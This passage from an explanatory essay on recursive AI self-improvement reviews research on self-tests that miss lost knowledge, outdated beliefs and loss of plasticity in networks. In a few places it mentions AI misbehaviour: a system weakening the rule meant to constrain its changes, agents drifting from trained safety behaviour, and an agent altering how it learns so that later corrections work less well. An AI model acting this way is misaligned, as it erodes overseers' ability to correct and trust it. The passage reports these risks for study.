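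The guarantee assumes that the test examples are independent of the training data and come from the same unchanging source, and that the system cannot weaken the rule. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they do not fully solve this last problem, since a rule that protects the first rule would need protection too. They also prove that without the cap on flexibility, a series of changes that each look like improvements can remove any general guarantee that the system will learn. A system without that guarantee may still learn well, however, and they note that modern neural networks often perform far better than worst-case theory suggests.

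### Damage that tests do not detect

The best evidence for lasting damage concerns the tests a system uses to judge its own revisions. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists two failures that researchers have observed. Systems that adapt to new tasks can get worse at old ones, and a system that writes its own tests can select a revised version of itself that does worse on a protected evaluation. Keeping every earlier version does not help if the system's tests fail to show that an earlier one was better.

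Rarely needed abilities are the hardest to protect. If an ability matters in one question out of a thousand, a test of 1,000 random questions has a 37 percent chance of containing no such question. With 3,000 questions the chance falls to 5 percent, but a test with only one or two relevant questions would still measure the ability poorly. If each successor lost 1 percent of the knowledge that no test covered, only 37 percent of it would remain after 100 rounds, even as every test score rose.

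The system could still reverse such a loss by using its earliest version or the original data to teach its next successor. The loss would last only if nobody noticed it or if someone had deleted the old material.

A self-improving system could become less safe without losing any ability. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) suggests that agents which keep refining themselves towards a goal can drift away from the safety behaviour their developers trained into them. A system that tracked only its abilities would have no reason to reverse this drift, which could be dangerous. But its abilities could still keep growing, so this concern is separate from a decline in learning.

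### A world that changes

Old versions and old data are much less useful if the world has changed. Suppose that each year 10 percent of a system's correct beliefs go out of date, and the system corrects 40 percent of its outdated beliefs. The share of its beliefs that are correct settles at 80 percent, where it loses 8 percentage points each year and regains 8.

Suppose the explosion transforms the economy and technology so quickly that 30 percent of the system's correct beliefs go out of date each year. If the system still corrects 40 percent of its outdated beliefs each year, its accuracy falls to about 57 percent. The system is undamaged and learns as well as before, but it gives more wrong answers about the present. Restoring an earlier version would reduce its accuracy further.

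Outdated knowledge is the most plausible route to degradation for a system that tests itself carefully, because it requires no hidden flaw. It does require outside information to arrive too slowly, so the dispute about data matters here too. Some subjects would suffer more than others, since knowledge of prices, laws and newly invented machines can go out of date within months, while mathematical proofs stay valid. A system that checked its predictions against current events would notice the decline, even if it could not gather information fast enough to stop it.

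### Networks that become worse at learning

A system can also keep all its present abilities while becoming worse at acquiring new ones. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) warns that an agent able to change how it learns could preserve its short-term performance while making later corrections less effective. A similar decline in learning, called loss of plasticity, can occur in neural networks without any self-modification.

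Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) gave the best-known demonstration in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*. They trained networks on a long series of equally difficult tasks. In each task, the network had to tell two kinds of picture apart, such as cats and houses. The networks reached up to 88 percent accuracy on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task they did no better than a linear network, one of the simplest kinds. Many of their units, the small components that do the calculations, had become inactive or redundant.

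Self-training played no part in this, since all the pictures and labels came from outside. Loss of plasticity therefore differs from model collapse, and new human data would not cure it. It also differs from forgetting, because the problem is learning new tasks, not remembering old ones. A self-improving AI with this problem would improve more slowly or stop improving, and it could fall behind if the world changed.

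Developers usually avoid the problem by training a new network from scratch on the old and new data together. To test how much this helps, Dohare and colleagues gave an image network five new categories at a time, up to 100, and compared it with networks trained from scratch on the same categories. The network that kept learning was more accurate at first, but it fell behind after about 40 categories, and by the end its accuracy was 5 percent lower.

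Continual backpropagation can also prevent the loss of learning ability without starting again. It regularly resets a tiny number of the least-used units to random starting values. In the experiment with 100 categories, it removed the disadvantage entirely. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) reports a partial remedy. As a network's internal numbers grow, training adjustments become proportionally smaller, and enlarging them can restore many of the favourable conditions of early training.

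Language models, at least small ones, also lose plasticity. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained models with 5 million to 314 million parameters on eight languages in rotation, switching languages every 5 billion tokens. After each full cycle, they measured how quickly a copy of the model could learn Vietnamese. The smallest models started getting worse at this after the first cycle, while one with 83 million parameters kept improving until the seventh. The effects were small, at most a few percent in the larger models.

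Making a model larger delays the loss of plasticity but does not prevent it. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues fitted a curve on which a model ten times as large can train on about 6.7 times as much text before its plasticity starts to fall. On that curve, the decline would start after about 9 trillion tokens for a model with 7 billion parameters. Meta trained the smaller version of Llama 3, which is about that size, on far more text than that. The 9 trillion figure is a rough guess, because it extends the curve to a model more than 20 times as large as any in the experiment.

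They also found that three of the smaller models lost plasticity even when they trained on a constant mixture of all eight languages, with no changes of task. Retraining from scratch therefore stops the damage from passing from one generation to the next, but a single long training run can still cause it. This could matter for reinforcement learning, which begins after pre-training has used up some of the network's capacity to change.

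Retraining also takes time. If every successor has to be trained from scratch, each generation takes at least as long as a full training run, which slows phase 2 of an explosion. A system that kept training the same network could go through rounds faster, but only if resetting units or a similar method worked at that scale. Like Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, it could check whether the method was working by keeping one subject out of training and regularly measuring how fast a copy of the network learned it.
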